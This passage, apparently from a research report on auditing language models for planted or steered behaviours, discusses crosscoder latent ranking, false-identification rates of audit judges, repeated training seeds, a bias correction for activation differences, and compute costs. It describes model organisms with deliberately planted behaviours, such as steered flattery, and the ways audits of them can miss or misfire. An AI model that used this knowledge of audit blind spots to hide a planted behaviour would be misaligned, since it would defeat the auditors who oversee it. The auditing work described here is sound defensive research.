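Choosing how many latents to test involves a similar trade-off. *Delta-Crosscoder* tested three for each model, and usually only the highest-ranked had a causal effect. Testing so few limits false alarms, but with other dictionaries and rankings, causal latents can be much further down the list, as they were in GPT-4o.

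Auditors should also measure how often their tools identify a behaviour that isn't there. *The Model Organism Lottery* did this by applying each judge to models with a different planted behaviour from the one it tests for. For activation oracles, the false-identification rate was between 2.7% and 6.4% at one layer and zero at a later one. Nearly all the false identifications came from a single prompt about a future ruled by intelligent machines, and a problem like this is easy to fix once found.

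### Repeated seeds

Training runs vary with the random seed. *Conditional misalignment* used three to six runs per setting in its data-mixing experiments, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used two or three, and Tang and colleagues used one. For the tutor, three runs each of the benign and unsteered models would show roughly how much chance matters, but would not amount to a significance test. If the steered model came from the same distribution as three benign runs, it would still have the highest score of the four a quarter of the time, so only a gap much larger than the spread between runs is convincing.

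Repeating the steered run shows whether the flattery comes from the method or is specific to one model. But the company will release that particular model, and its flattery is a problem whether or not a second run would produce it too.

Reruns also correct a bias in the length of activation differences. Small random changes in thousands of dimensions add up. An error of 0.05 in each of 4,096 dimensions adds 10.24 to the squared length, more than the real change of $2.5^2 = 6.25$ in the example. If $\delta^{(1)}$ and $\delta^{(2)}$ are the steered-minus-benign differences from two separate pairs of runs, with independent errors that average zero, then

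$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta^{(1)} \cdot \delta^{(2)}\big] = \lVert \delta \rVert^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the change that the runs have in common. The errors cancel on average, so the product is a better estimate than the squared length of either difference.

### Compute cost

Training small models takes little compute. Grant and colleagues' runs took about 15 minutes each on an H100, and most of the fine-tunes in *The Model Organism Lottery*, which have about a billion parameters, took around 30 minutes each on an older A100. Three benign runs, three unsteered runs and two steered reruns would therefore take perhaps two to four GPU-hours. Extracting a trait direction from each of the four models would take less than four more.

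Jiralerspong and Bricken trained crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations, and *Delta-Crosscoder* used about 200 million tokens. Running two 8-billion-parameter models up to their middle layer on 200 million tokens takes roughly $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or two to three hours on one H100 at realistic efficiency. Training the dictionary and generating the models' answers take additional compute, and the benign control doubles the total compute.

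Control models are most expensive when the intervention happens during a long stage of post-training, because the company must repeat that stage to train the benign and unsteered models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, one such run took about four hours on four H100s for a model with only a billion parameters. For a large production model, the company may be able to afford only one control run, or none, and the auditor would then have to work mostly from the base and final models.
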